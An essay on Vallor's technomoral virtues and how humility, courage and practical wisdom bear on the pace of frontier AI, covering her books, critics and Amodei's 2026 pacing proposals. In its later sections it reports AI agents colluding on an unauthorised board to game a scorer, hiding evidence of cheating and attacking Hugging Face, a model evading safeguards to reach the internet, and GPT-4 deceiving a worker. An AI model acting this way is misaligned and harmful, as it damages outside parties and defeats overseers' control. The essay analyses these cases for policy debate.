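# Humility, courage and practical wisdom in decisions about the pace of frontier AI

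## Vallor's technomoral virtues and the decision about pace

The technomoral virtues are character traits that, according to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, people need to live well with technologies whose effects they cannot foresee. Vallor set out twelve of them in *Technology and the Virtues: A Philosophical Guide to a Future Worth Wanting* (2016), which she wrote while teaching at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley. Three of the twelve, humility, courage and practical wisdom, bear directly on how fast companies should train, use and release frontier AI, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. AI developers, researchers and governments were divided on that question in 2026.

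Most people in the dispute over pace do not cite Vallor, and many never mention virtue. They argue about risks, rivals and evidence. Vallor's vocabulary still helps in understanding them, because much of their criticism of one another is about character. They see their opponents as reckless, timid or too sure of themselves. But restating a company's or critic's case in terms of virtue is an interpretation, which the company or critic might not accept.

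### Virtue ethics in outline

Moral philosophers usually sort theories of ethics into three families. Deontologists judge an action by rules and duties, consequentialists judge it by its results, and virtue ethicists start with the traits a person shows in acting. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, an introduction to virtue ethics for people who design software, adds that a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons. So a company that delays a product because it has run short of computers has not shown restraint, even if the delay does some good.

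A virtue is a stable trait. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024), a paper on ethics courses for engineers, compares it to a skill. Skiing well once does not make someone an excellent skier, and likewise one honest answer does not make someone an honest person. People acquire virtues by practice, which philosophers call habituation. A person does the right thing, at first perhaps with effort or by imitating someone she admires, comes to see why it is right, and repeats it until she does it readily and even with pleasure. Aristotle, the Greek philosopher whose work is the source of most Western virtue ethics, thought that habit perfects the virtues. *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* draws on him to argue that one-off measurements cannot capture how a technology affects people's ability to live well.

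On this account, people become careful through habituation, by taking care over and over. This is a problem for anyone who plans to start being careful once a technology has become dangerous, because people who have spent years cutting corners in small matters will find it hard to stop in a large one.

Aristotle also held that each virtue is a mean, the fitting response between a fault of excess and a fault of deficiency. Suppose a bather is struggling in the waves at a beach. A strong swimmer who stays on the sand because the water is cold is cowardly, while a weak swimmer who plunges in, and so gives the lifeguard two people to rescue, is rash. The courageous response depends on who is there, how well they swim, how rough the sea is and how far away the lifeguard is. It may be to swim out at once or, for a weak swimmer, to run for help. The mean need not be the halfway point between staying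 and swimming, since wading in up to the waist would help nobody.

Vallor (2017), in *Technology and the Virtues: a Response to My Critics*, calls Aristotle's mean "a strong heuristic rather than a fixed metaphysical principle". She points out that Aristotle himself had trouble fitting it to every virtue, since nobody can be too just or too wise, some of the faults have no name, and some virtues are very close to one of their extremes. She also recalls his advice that people who know which way they lean should pull towards the opposite extreme, because the moderate path then becomes easier to see. On that advice, someone who loves speed should give the case for delay more consideration than feels natural, and someone who distrusts new technology should do the same with the case for speed.

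A person needs practical wisdom to find the mean in a particular case. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis* and some translators render as prudence, is the ability to judge well what to do for a good end. Most virtue ethicists think it binds the other virtues together. Gorichanaz notes that without it, someone trying to be courageous may turn out merely foolhardy. Cleverness is not enough, since a clever person can serve a bad end.

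### Why Vallor turns to character

*Envisioning the Good Life in the 21st Century and Beyond*, the introduction to Vallor's (2016) book, starts from ethics in its oldest sense, the question of how to live well. Tools have always changed what people can do. A bow and arrow let a hunter kill an animal, or a human rival, from a safe distance. For most of history, the effects of choices about using tools stayed within one group or locality. Vallor argues that what people do with technology now routinely affects strangers on the other side of the planet, other species and future generations. Decisions about how to live have also become decisions about technology, and she calls them technomoral choices.

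Nobody making these choices can foresee how fast-changing technologies will reshape their society, a condition Vallor calls acute technosocial opacity. Predicting the next invention is easier than predicting how people will use it and how it will change them, because its use and effects depend on politics, markets and culture as well as engineering. Plato, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their children would face roughly the same moral situations they had faced. Vallor thinks this assumption no longer holds.

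Vallor then asks how modern moral theories cope with technological change. Her example of a rule is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which a person may act only on a principle that she could will everyone to follow. Although the rule mentions no particular time or place, technological change makes it hard to apply, because a person has to picture the world in which everyone follows her principle. To decide whether she could will a world full of social robots, she would need to know what roles the robots play and how they alter dealings between people, and she knows neither. Gorichanaz gives a more everyday example, which is to imagine asking in 2005 whether it would be good for everyone to be on Facebook. Narrower rules have a simpler problem, because people wrote them for the situations they knew, and those situations change.

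Vallor thinks consequentialists fare no better. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill say people should choose the action that promises the most happiness overall. This requires probabilities, and she thinks nobody can assign reliable ones, because there are too many possible lines of development, they interact, and many effects come from the combined choices of many groups. Mill relied on centuries of experience about what makes people happy, and it is unclear how much of it still applies. Vallor adds a difficulty from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who write of "Ultimate Harm", an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. She argues that a single technology, such as nanomedicine or geoengineering, might prevent or cause such a harm, and that no one knows enough to work out the odds.

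Where neither rules nor forecasts are enough, Vallor proposes cultivating people who can judge well in situations nobody predicted. She writes that no ethical framework can remove the opacity of the future, and she offers hers as a strategy for coping with it. She compares the virtues to a blind man's cane, which lets him feel out the next step but not the shape of the road.

Vallor's case against rules and forecasts proves less than it may seem to. A principle that cannot settle a question may still help a person see what she needs to find out. Opacity also comes in degrees. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model next month, with test results available, can foresee more than a Kantian asking whether she can will a future full of robots. Opacity is a problem for judgement too, because people become skilled by acting, seeing what follows and correcting themselves. They need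 some standard for telling better results from worse ones, and they learn little from practice if conditions change before the results come in.

Howard Curzer, one of three philosophers who commented on the book at a conference session in 2017, raised a related worry that Vallor called legitimate: if technology changes social life too quickly, people may struggle to form stable moral habits at all. Part of her answer is that people will have to get good at improvising. But a habit that becomes too fluid is no longer a habit, so she suggests there may be an upper limit to how fast and how often new technologies should disrupt people's lives and institutions. She adds that no law of nature or economics requires anyone to go faster. She qualifies the limit with "perhaps", gives no figure for it, and is discussing social disruption, not the training of AI models. Still, her argument about pace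 doesn't depend on any particular forecast of disaster, because its concern is that too much speed would erode the capacities people need to judge how fast to go.

Reviewers have found other gaps. Huff, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thinks Vallor at times overstates how new the situation is, since the move from farms to factories upset families and communities long before the information age. He grants that the pace of change has become a major feature of moral life. Williams (2018), in *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations*, objects that the book leaves out resistance from people who make money from technology as it is and so have an interest in opposing a more thoughtful approach. The objection applies with some force to AI developers, who would have to practise restraint while investors and customers reward speed.

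Vallor acknowledges a bootstrapping problem. People need technomoral wisdom soon to meet dangers that their lack of it has created, but the same lack keeps many of them from noticing those dangers. She proposes a cycle in which moral education leads people to design somewhat better technologies, they form better habits by using them, and those habits lead them to design better technologies again. This cycle would presumably take years, but a developer planning its next model may have months.

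### Three traditions and seven elements

Vallor draws her account from Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics. Williams lists four commitments that Vallor finds in all three: to a highest human good, to virtues as cultivated states of character, to a practical path of self-cultivation, and to a general conception of what human beings are like.

Vallor looks for what she calls resonances among the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions, ideas close enough that people from different cultures can discuss them. She does not claim that the traditions agree, and she expects to find commitments in each that are "simply wrong". Confucian thought supplies an ethics of family life, in which Aristotle took little interest. From Buddhism she takes attention to suffering and vulnerability, and the habit of seeing one's own concerns as part of a larger moral whole. Emily McRae, another of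 the 2017 commentators, asked whether the Buddhist material added anything of substance to an Aristotelian project. Vallor replied that people whose ideas of the good life conflict now have to deliberate together, and that an ethic meant for all of them cannot start from one culture. She treats her three traditions as a "proof of concept" and names others she might have used, including Islamic, Hindu and African ones. This matters in practice for frontier AI because companies in both the United States and China are building it.

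From the three traditions Vallor extracts seven elements of moral self-cultivation. These are practices by which people become virtuous, and they remain part of being virtuous afterwards:

- moral habituation, learning to act well by doing it and improving over time;
- relational understanding, knowing one's roles and one's relationships with other people;
- reflective self-examination, checking one's conduct against one's moral aspirations;
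- intentional self-direction of moral development, taking charge of one's own improvement;
- perceptual attention to moral salience, noticing the facts in a situation that matter morally;
- prudential judgment, choosing well among the available means to a good end;
- appropriate extension of moral concern, caring about the right beings, to the right degree and in the right manner.

Prudential judgment is the closest of the seven to practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it. Vallor reserves the word "wisdom" for something wider.

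### The twelve virtues, and three definitions

Vallor lists twelve technomoral virtues. Besides humility, courage and technomoral wisdom, they are honesty, justice, self-control, empathy, care, civility, perspective, flexibility and magnanimity. She deliberately uses old names because she thinks new technology calls for existing human capacities, adapted to new conditions, rather than new traits of character. For example, people who once kept informed by watching the evening news have to find another way to do so.

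Vallor presents her list as provisional and open to additions. Huff proposes two: discretion, for a world in which anyone can publish anything from a phone, and resolve, for keeping one's moral bearings among people who see things very differently. He also finds the list untidy, since an Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective are features of every virtue rather than virtues in their own right. He thinks this looseness may suit a list that Vallor wants others to develop, but he finds the framework as a whole highly abstract.

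Vallor's definition of humility has three parts. Humility is "a recognition of the real limits of our technological knowledge and ability". It includes "reverence and wonder at the universe's retained power to surprise and confound us". It also requires people to renounce "the blind faith that new technologies inevitably lead to human mastery" of the environment and control over it. Because the definition rejects faith that this outcome is inevitable, a humble person may still believe, with excellent reasons, that a technology will probably do great good, as long as she doesn't take it for granted.

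Vallor defines courage as "a reliable disposition toward intelligent fear and hope" concerning "the moral and material dangers and opportunities presented by emerging technologies". She starts from an older sense of courage, in which a courageous person fears doing wrong more than she fears the harm she may suffer for doing right. Vallor's definition keeps fear and adds hope, so a person can fall short by fearing a technology too much or too little, or by expecting too much or too little of it. The definition also covers both "moral and material" dangers, so taking part in something wrong counts as a danger, just as losing one's money or life does. Raicu's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* gives a shorter version without the words "moral and material", taken from a talk Vallor gave a few months before the book came out.

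Technomoral wisdom is Vallor's name for practical wisdom about technology. She describes it as a general condition of moral expertise in which people express each of the other eleven virtues, individually and collectively, so as to live well with new technologies. Those who have it rely on good moral habits to "cultivate and integrate the virtues essential to flourishing" in the world they live in. Williams reads it as the means of unifying the other virtues, so nobody can settle a question of pace by appealing to humility or courage alone. A developer that holds a model back out of humility still has to ask whether the delay is fair to the people the model would have helped, and one that presses ahead in the name of courage has to ask whether that is fair to the people it puts at risk.

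### The choices inside a pace decision

Vallor's book applies the virtues to social media, surveillance, robotics and biomedical enhancement. Applying them to the pace of frontier AI is difficult because the developers are mostly companies, and virtues belong primarily to people. In 2017 Vallor considered whether a company could consistently show moral courage and, if so, whether that courage would be more than the combined effect of courageous employees and executives. She left both questions open. In most virtue traditions, character requires not only appropriate actions but also appropriate beliefs, feelings and motives, which she was unsure an organisation could have.

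It is often possible to judge decisions about pace without settling whether a company itself can have a character. Executives, board members and researchers have characters, and a company's procedures make it easier or harder for them to act on what they see. A researcher may have the courage to report a worrying test result, but whether the report reaches anyone with the power to stop a release depends on those procedures.

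A pace decision is a developer's choice about when to train, use internally or release a frontier system, or whether to hold it back. A developer makes several of these decisions, at different times and on different evidence, and can be bold in one and cautious in another.

Starting a training run commits a developer to weeks or months of computation, and often to very large sums, before anyone can test the resulting system. Until then, the developer can only extrapolate from smaller or older models. Not starting the run prevents any harm the system could do, but also any good. Once the company has paid for a model, it has a strong reason to use it, so a developer that starts a run intending to be cautious later has made caution harder for itself.

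Using a finished model internally to build its successor is a separate choice. It can speed up all later development, even though no customer uses the model and outsiders may see nothing of it. Staff have the model write code, design experiments or check results. If the successor then helps build an even more capable system, which does the same in turn, the process becomes what AI researchers call recursive self-improvement.

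Release makes the model available to the public, paying customers or selected users. A company can later restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use. Release is also when most people begin to benefit from the model and when the developer learns about behaviour that its own tests missed.

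A developer may withhold a finished model until it passes a particular test, share it with only a few trusted organisations, or shelve it for good. This choice is a limited guide to the developer's pace, because withholding a model does little to slow the growth of capabilities unless the developer also refrains from using it internally. A company that keeps its best system from the public but uses it to help develop the next one can look cautious while moving faster than a competitor that sells everything it makes.

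Disclosure means telling others what the model can do, how it failed in testing, and what the company plans to build next. Governments, rivals and the public need this information to judge what they should do themselves, though disclosing it does not in itself make anyone faster or slower. Disclosure calls for honesty as well as the other three virtues. Vallor defines honesty as "an exemplary respect for truth" together with the practical skill of expressing that respect appropriately. This skill is hard to exercise with frontier AI because silence leaves everyone outside the company guessing, while a full account of a dangerous ability may help someone else reproduce it, and a report of rapid progress may spur rivals to hurry.

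## Vallor's own view of the race to build advanced AI

Developers have usually decided that a system is worth building before they decide when to train or release it. Vallor's 2024 writing on AI is mostly about that first decision. She published a book, *The AI Mirror*, and a shorter essay in the magazine *Noema* that year, two years before the dispute over pace. By then she had worked for Google as an AI ethicist and moved to the University of Edinburgh, where she directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures.

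### The danger to human judgement

In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor compares systems that learn from data about people to mirrors. These systems include the tools that advise on parole or hiring and the language models behind chatbots. She told the magazine Nautilus late in 2024 that people who brush their teeth at a mirror know there is no second face behind the glass. In her view, a chatbot likewise reflects human intelligence without having any. She also uses the comparison to argue that these systems extend old patterns into the future, whereas people can imagine and choose something the data does not contain. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this contrast her most original claim.

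In her *Noema* essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, at a conference in September 2023. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could count as "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor allows that brains may do some kind of biological computation, but she was disturbed that Bengio would not, at least at first, grant that human intelligence is more than completing tasks. She finds the same narrow view in OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This definition leaves out activities with no market price, such as playing with a child.

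Vallor worries that people who accept this picture will come to see themselves as slow, unreliable versions of the machine. When she explains to an audience that a chatbot only generates expected patterns of words, someone often replies that people do the same. She told Nautilus that people will not deal with climate change or the weakening of democracy unless they recover confidence in their ability to reason and decide together.

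Vallor's argument doesn't depend on AI being malicious or very capable. People learn to judge by judging, so an institution that hands its decisions to AI deprives them of practice. She calls the result "moral deskilling", a phrase quoted in Comment magazine's review of the book. Talk of superhuman machines makes handing over decisions look sensible, because it seems perverse to insist on human judgment if a machine's is better. Delegating to AI also suits people in power, because opaque systems offer them what Vallor calls "a virtually bulletproof accountability shield" (quoted in Hudson, 2025, *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*). Each act of delegation may look reasonable by itself, and people who are out of practice are less likely to notice what they have lost.

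The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor underrates people's ability to correct their own mistakes. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in faked photographs of fairies, but people have since learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. Story expects them to adjust to language models in much the same way. This is a fair answer to the fear that users will go on mistaking chatbots for minds, but a weaker one to deskilling, because someone who knows that a tool has no mind can still lose a skill by relying on it. The example also shows that people can be slow to adjust, since photography was about eighty years old when the fairies fooled Conan Doyle.

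### The bootstrapping problem

Vallor argued in 2016 that people need wisdom to escape dangers that their lack of wisdom keeps them from seeing. She returns to this difficulty in chapter 6 of *The AI Mirror*, "AI and the Bootstrapping Problem". AI makes the difficulty worse because people need good judgement to direct the technology, but may use it in ways that take away their chances to acquire that judgement.

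In *The AI Mirror*, a review of the book for business ethicists, Smith and Bakiner (2025) mention that AI has begun to stand in for doctors' case-by-case clinical judgements. Suppose a hospital has its junior doctors accept a system's diagnoses. The senior doctors can still catch its errors because they trained without it. Twenty years later they have retired, and their successors have never had to make a diagnosis themselves. The hospital now depends more on the system and has fewer people who can tell when it is wrong. People could lose moral judgement in the same way, with the added problem that a bad moral decision may never show up as an error.

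Vallor traces part of the problem to an old division between making things and judging what is good. Van Bussel (2025) reports in *AI as a Mirror* that she blames Plato, who excluded craftsmen from political deliberation. She thinks the division persists in an industry that admires technical skill and treats moral skill as someone else's responsibility. Graeff reports in *The AI Mirror book review* that she objects to Silicon Valley's esteem for perseverance and efficiency, and that she wants engineers to stop separating technical and moral excellence, since "neither alone is adequate for our times". Perseverance and efficiency are valuable only when the goal is worthwhile. Vallor told Nautilus, for example, that nobody would congratulate her for being the most efficient person alive at burning down houses.

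She also told Nautilus about a conversation with a leader in AGI development. She tried to explain to him that justice has no mathematical solution, because people's values and interests conflict and can't all be measured on a single scale, so people have to deliberate and negotiate. He replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math." Someone who thinks this way would see little reason to consult anyone else about what to build or how fast to build it.

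### Purpose before speed

Story lists three ideals that Vallor wants AI designers to take more seriously: restraint, restoration and care. Restraint includes refusing some applications altogether. Vallor would reject those that "unjustly and irresponsibly endanger, impoverish, and diminish us" (quoted in Comment). Restoration means valuing repair as much as making new things. Care means using technology to protect, heal, feed and teach people. Comment describes one of her examples, a system that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors, so that a person still does the listening. In the *Noema* essay she asks for AI that cleans up polluted places, maintains infrastructure, analyses climate and crops, and saves people from filling in tax forms.

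Vallor's view implies that before a developer asks how fast to build a system, or starts a training run, it should be able to say what the system is for and whom it will help. "To stay ahead of our rivals" would not be an answer, because it doesn't identify any good the system will do. The developer might then build a tool for studying crop diseases as fast as it safely can, but never build an automated parole judge, however much time it has for testing. A policy that slowed both projects equally would not address her concern about what each system is for.

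Frontier models are harder to treat this way because they have no single application. The same model could match callers with counsellors or replace the counsellors. A developer that followed Vallor's advice would have to refuse particular uses and customers, or decline to train particular abilities. It would have to do so early, before the cost of the model gave it a reason to accept any use that pays.

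Comment's reviewer finds her guidance too vague to act on, since nobody favours endangering people unjustly and she does not say which risks are just. Smith and Bakiner agree that she offers little on governance but think one should not ask too much of one book. The complaint still has force, because two executives could both accept her principle and disagree about nearly every product. Van Bussel adds that engineers with good characters have little power in a company that puts its shareholders first. Vallor, though, calls for regulation and different economic incentives as well as good character. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* reports that she answers those who say rules kill innovation with the example of cars and aircraft, two industries that kept innovating after governments regulated them.

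Story criticizes Vallor for saying too little about the good AI could do as a mirror. People value memoirs, rituals and historical novels for the different ways they reflect people back to themselves, and AI might have a comparable value of its own. If so, a developer asking what its system is for has more good answers than Vallor explores.

Vallor told Nautilus that she does not want AI to halt. She wants it to advance "in ways that are wisely selected and steered and governed", and she worries that anger at the industry will turn people against useful applications too. Her remark concerns the direction of AI more than its speed, and it does not commit her to supporting or opposing the slowdown that some developers and their staff proposed in 2026. That July, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum drew a similar distinction on her essay website, *Thinking in Public*. Her piece *Pacing is not direction*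 discusses a statement that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed.

### Takeover and longtermism

Vallor thinks that many who want to slow AI down are wrong to fear that a future system will escape human control. According to Story, she attributes worries about an AI takeover, such as those of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, to colonial anxieties about power and domination, and sees no reason to believe an AGI would want to dominate anyone. She also denies that current methods lead to AGI. Smith and Bakiner report that she calls the actual threat from AGI "negligible".

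Her objection to longtermism follows from this. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims, because so many people may live then. Vallor replies that this view lets even highly speculative dangers outweigh the most urgent needs of people alive now or soon to be born. She thinks such reasoning diverts charitable money towards AI research, concentrates power and deepens inequality for the sake of systems that "can't think their way out of a paper bag" (quoted in both Comment and van Bussel). Story reports these views without disputing them.

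These claims are open to dispute. The origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified, and people whose ancestors conquered others may still be right to worry about losing power themselves. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it reach the goal. The case for worry therefore does not depend on a machine that wants to rule. And if AI reflects the human record, as Vallor's own comparison suggests, there is at least some reason to expect it to reproduce the conquest and deceit that fill that record.

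Vallor's objection to longtermism is stronger, but it doesn't apply to every concern about an AI takeover. Someone who gives no special weight to the far future can still fear a takeover within a few years, since it would harm people alive today. How much attention that danger deserves depends on how likely it is, which in turn depends on how capable AI is becoming.

### How far the mirror comparison holds

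Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Vallor's claim that AI's algorithms are "mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the unsustainable patterns of the past". If this means that AI cannot get beyond what people already know, a mathematical result from 2026 refutes it. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No earlier record contained such a proof. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

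In a second result that month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A system that only repeated prevailing opinion would have given 2 as the answer.

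Systems that learn from old data can produce such results partly because developers no longer train them by imitation alone. Developers also have models attempt problems and reward the answers that pass a check, so a model can learn methods that nobody wrote down. Vallor told Nautilus in 2024 that a chatbot's account of its reasoning collapses into nonsense under questioning, but that does not describe a proof whose every step a computer has verified. She could reply that Claude still does not think, because in her view thinking requires experience. She may be right, but a definition of thinking does not limit what a system can do, and her confidence about takeover depended on such a limit.

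The comparison holds better where no such check exists. Lean can check a proof step regardless of what earlier mathematicians believed, but no program can certify that a parole decision is just. Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool in 2018 because it ranked women lower, and a more capable system trained on similar records could repeat that bias more persuasively. Developers of such systems still have reason to fear that their products will repeat old habits and that users will mistake the results for sound judgement.

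Greater capability strengthens Vallor's argument about deskilling, because users get fewer reminders to think for themselves when a system is nearly always right. But it also makes her call for confidence in human judgement harder to defend, since in some fields that confidence will be a mistake. She then has to say that people lose something by not deciding for themselves, even when the machine would decide better. Hudson mentions her example of Multivac, a computer in Isaac Asimov's stories that predicts so well that democratic decisions become pointless. Its citizens might get good policies, but they would no longer govern themselves.

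Deskilling could also affect developers. A company that withholds a model from the public prevents customers from relying on it, but its own researchers may be relying on it to build the next system. Those researchers have to judge whether the company is going too fast, and on Vallor's account they keep the ability to judge only by exercising it.

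## The case for slowing down while continuing to build

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concluded that the whole AI industry, including Anthropic, was going too fast. He gave his reasons in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation and describes what Anthropic had changed since the first essay. The two essays are the fullest statement by a developer of the view that companies should slow down but keep building.

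Amodei argues mainly from risks and benefits, but he also uses the language of virtue. He calls building AI too fast "reckless" and says that Anthropic has sought "a middle way" and tried to put "prudence over profit". Prudence is one translation of Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, but Amodei seems to mean something closer to caution. When he writes that the risks now call for "even more prudence", he means that companies should go slower. A developer with practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense would sometimes speed up.

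Amodei thinks waiting could do harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right, some people will die because developers waited. Curing disease is also an answer he can give to Vallor's question about what the technology is for.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

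Anthropic's strategy had been to compete at the frontier and make safety part of the competition, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others, but by leading it also speeds up the whole field.

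He gives two reasons why he thinks this strategy now also needs a slower pace. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

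Faster progress would matter less if safety work sped up equally. AI can help with safety work too, but people have good reason not to let a system they do not yet trust certify itself as trustworthy. If capabilities grow twice as fast and checking them does not speed up, a company's safety work can fall behind even if the company spends as much on it as before.

The other reason is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and one of the three, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be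 working separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They most often said they joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents ended their runs early to gather information for the rest.

Amodei describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective. The investigation supports him on their devotion, but Greenblatt also reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They attacked an outside company because they were trying to get a good score. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The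 incident is good evidence of the faults, but the timetable is his own estimate.

The investigation does not settle whether slowing down is the right remedy, because by agreement with OpenAI it covered only one week of the agents' behaviour and excluded the company's safeguards. If ordinary security measures would have contained the agents, the incident is a stronger argument for better security at OpenAI than for slowing the industry. Amodei replies that similar but milder incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own, and that every developer should act as if this one had happened to it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports another case, in which an internal OpenAI model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

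### What Amodei proposes

The September essay proposes three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work alongside their staff, with roughly the same access as an employee. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to it. The second step needs government support because some agreements between competitors to slow down are legally difficult. By November, Amodei was describing the last step as coordination with China, combined with continued export controls.

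The November essay turns to legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the proposal, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises all five of its principles:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, with public disclosure of serious incidents;
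- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block releases, training or internal use that would put the public at unacceptable risk;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in the form of a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones;
- capability thresholds that a company may not cross, in training or deployment, without matching gains in safety and security.

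These rules would cover decisions that customers never see, such as starting a training run or using a finished model to build the next one. The speed limit applies to the second of these decisions. A 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds a year of using one model to build the next, however good the models become. Researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the limit would slow progress without stopping it.

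Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states may exceed. He also thinks a company that obeys the law should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### What Anthropic did

Those are proposals. By the end of November Anthropic had also acted by itself, in ways that affected training, release and internal use.

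Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He also says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

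Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause delayed some launches.

It also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its staff may use the model for safety and security work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. This restricts internal use, which the pause in releases does not.

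Anthropic also moved staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved from building models to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. They are also smaller than what he wants the law to require, since 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the wait but estimates that the training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

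Outsiders cannot easily tell how much restraint the training delay involved. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that the staff transfers, at least, were costly. The company's motive matters in virtue ethics and also helps predict what it will do next. A company that waited because it was worried about safety, rather than because the timing was convenient, will wait again in January if the worry remains.

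### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei did not always want a slowdown. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time because researchers could not have done much with the delay. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can observe the faults they want to correct. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

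This is a judgement about timing, which Aristotle considered part of virtue. He thought a courageous person fears the right things, in the right way and at the right time, and that recognising the right time takes practical wisdom. So the question is whether Amodei has identified the facts that matter.

He has a good case about the present. Greenblatt and his colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts in which agents planned, recruited one another and tried to hide evidence of cheating. No 2023 model could have sustained anything similar for days. Current models also help with the repairs, since Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding its 18,000 security issues.

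His judgement of 2023 is less convincing. There was already something to study. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test, admittedly contrived and run with human help, in which the model told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. More importantly, developers and governments could have used the time for more than studying models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, points out that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. Building those tools means drafting laws, working out how to verify agreements and negotiating with other countries, none of which requires a model capable of deceit. Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and that could also have taken place in 2023.

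His argument could also justify putting off a slowdown for ever, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. It needs some account of when the danger of continuing to build outweighs the value of learning more. Amodei's fear about what a swarm could do within six to twelve months provides one, so his case for slowing down now depends heavily on a forecast that others may reject.

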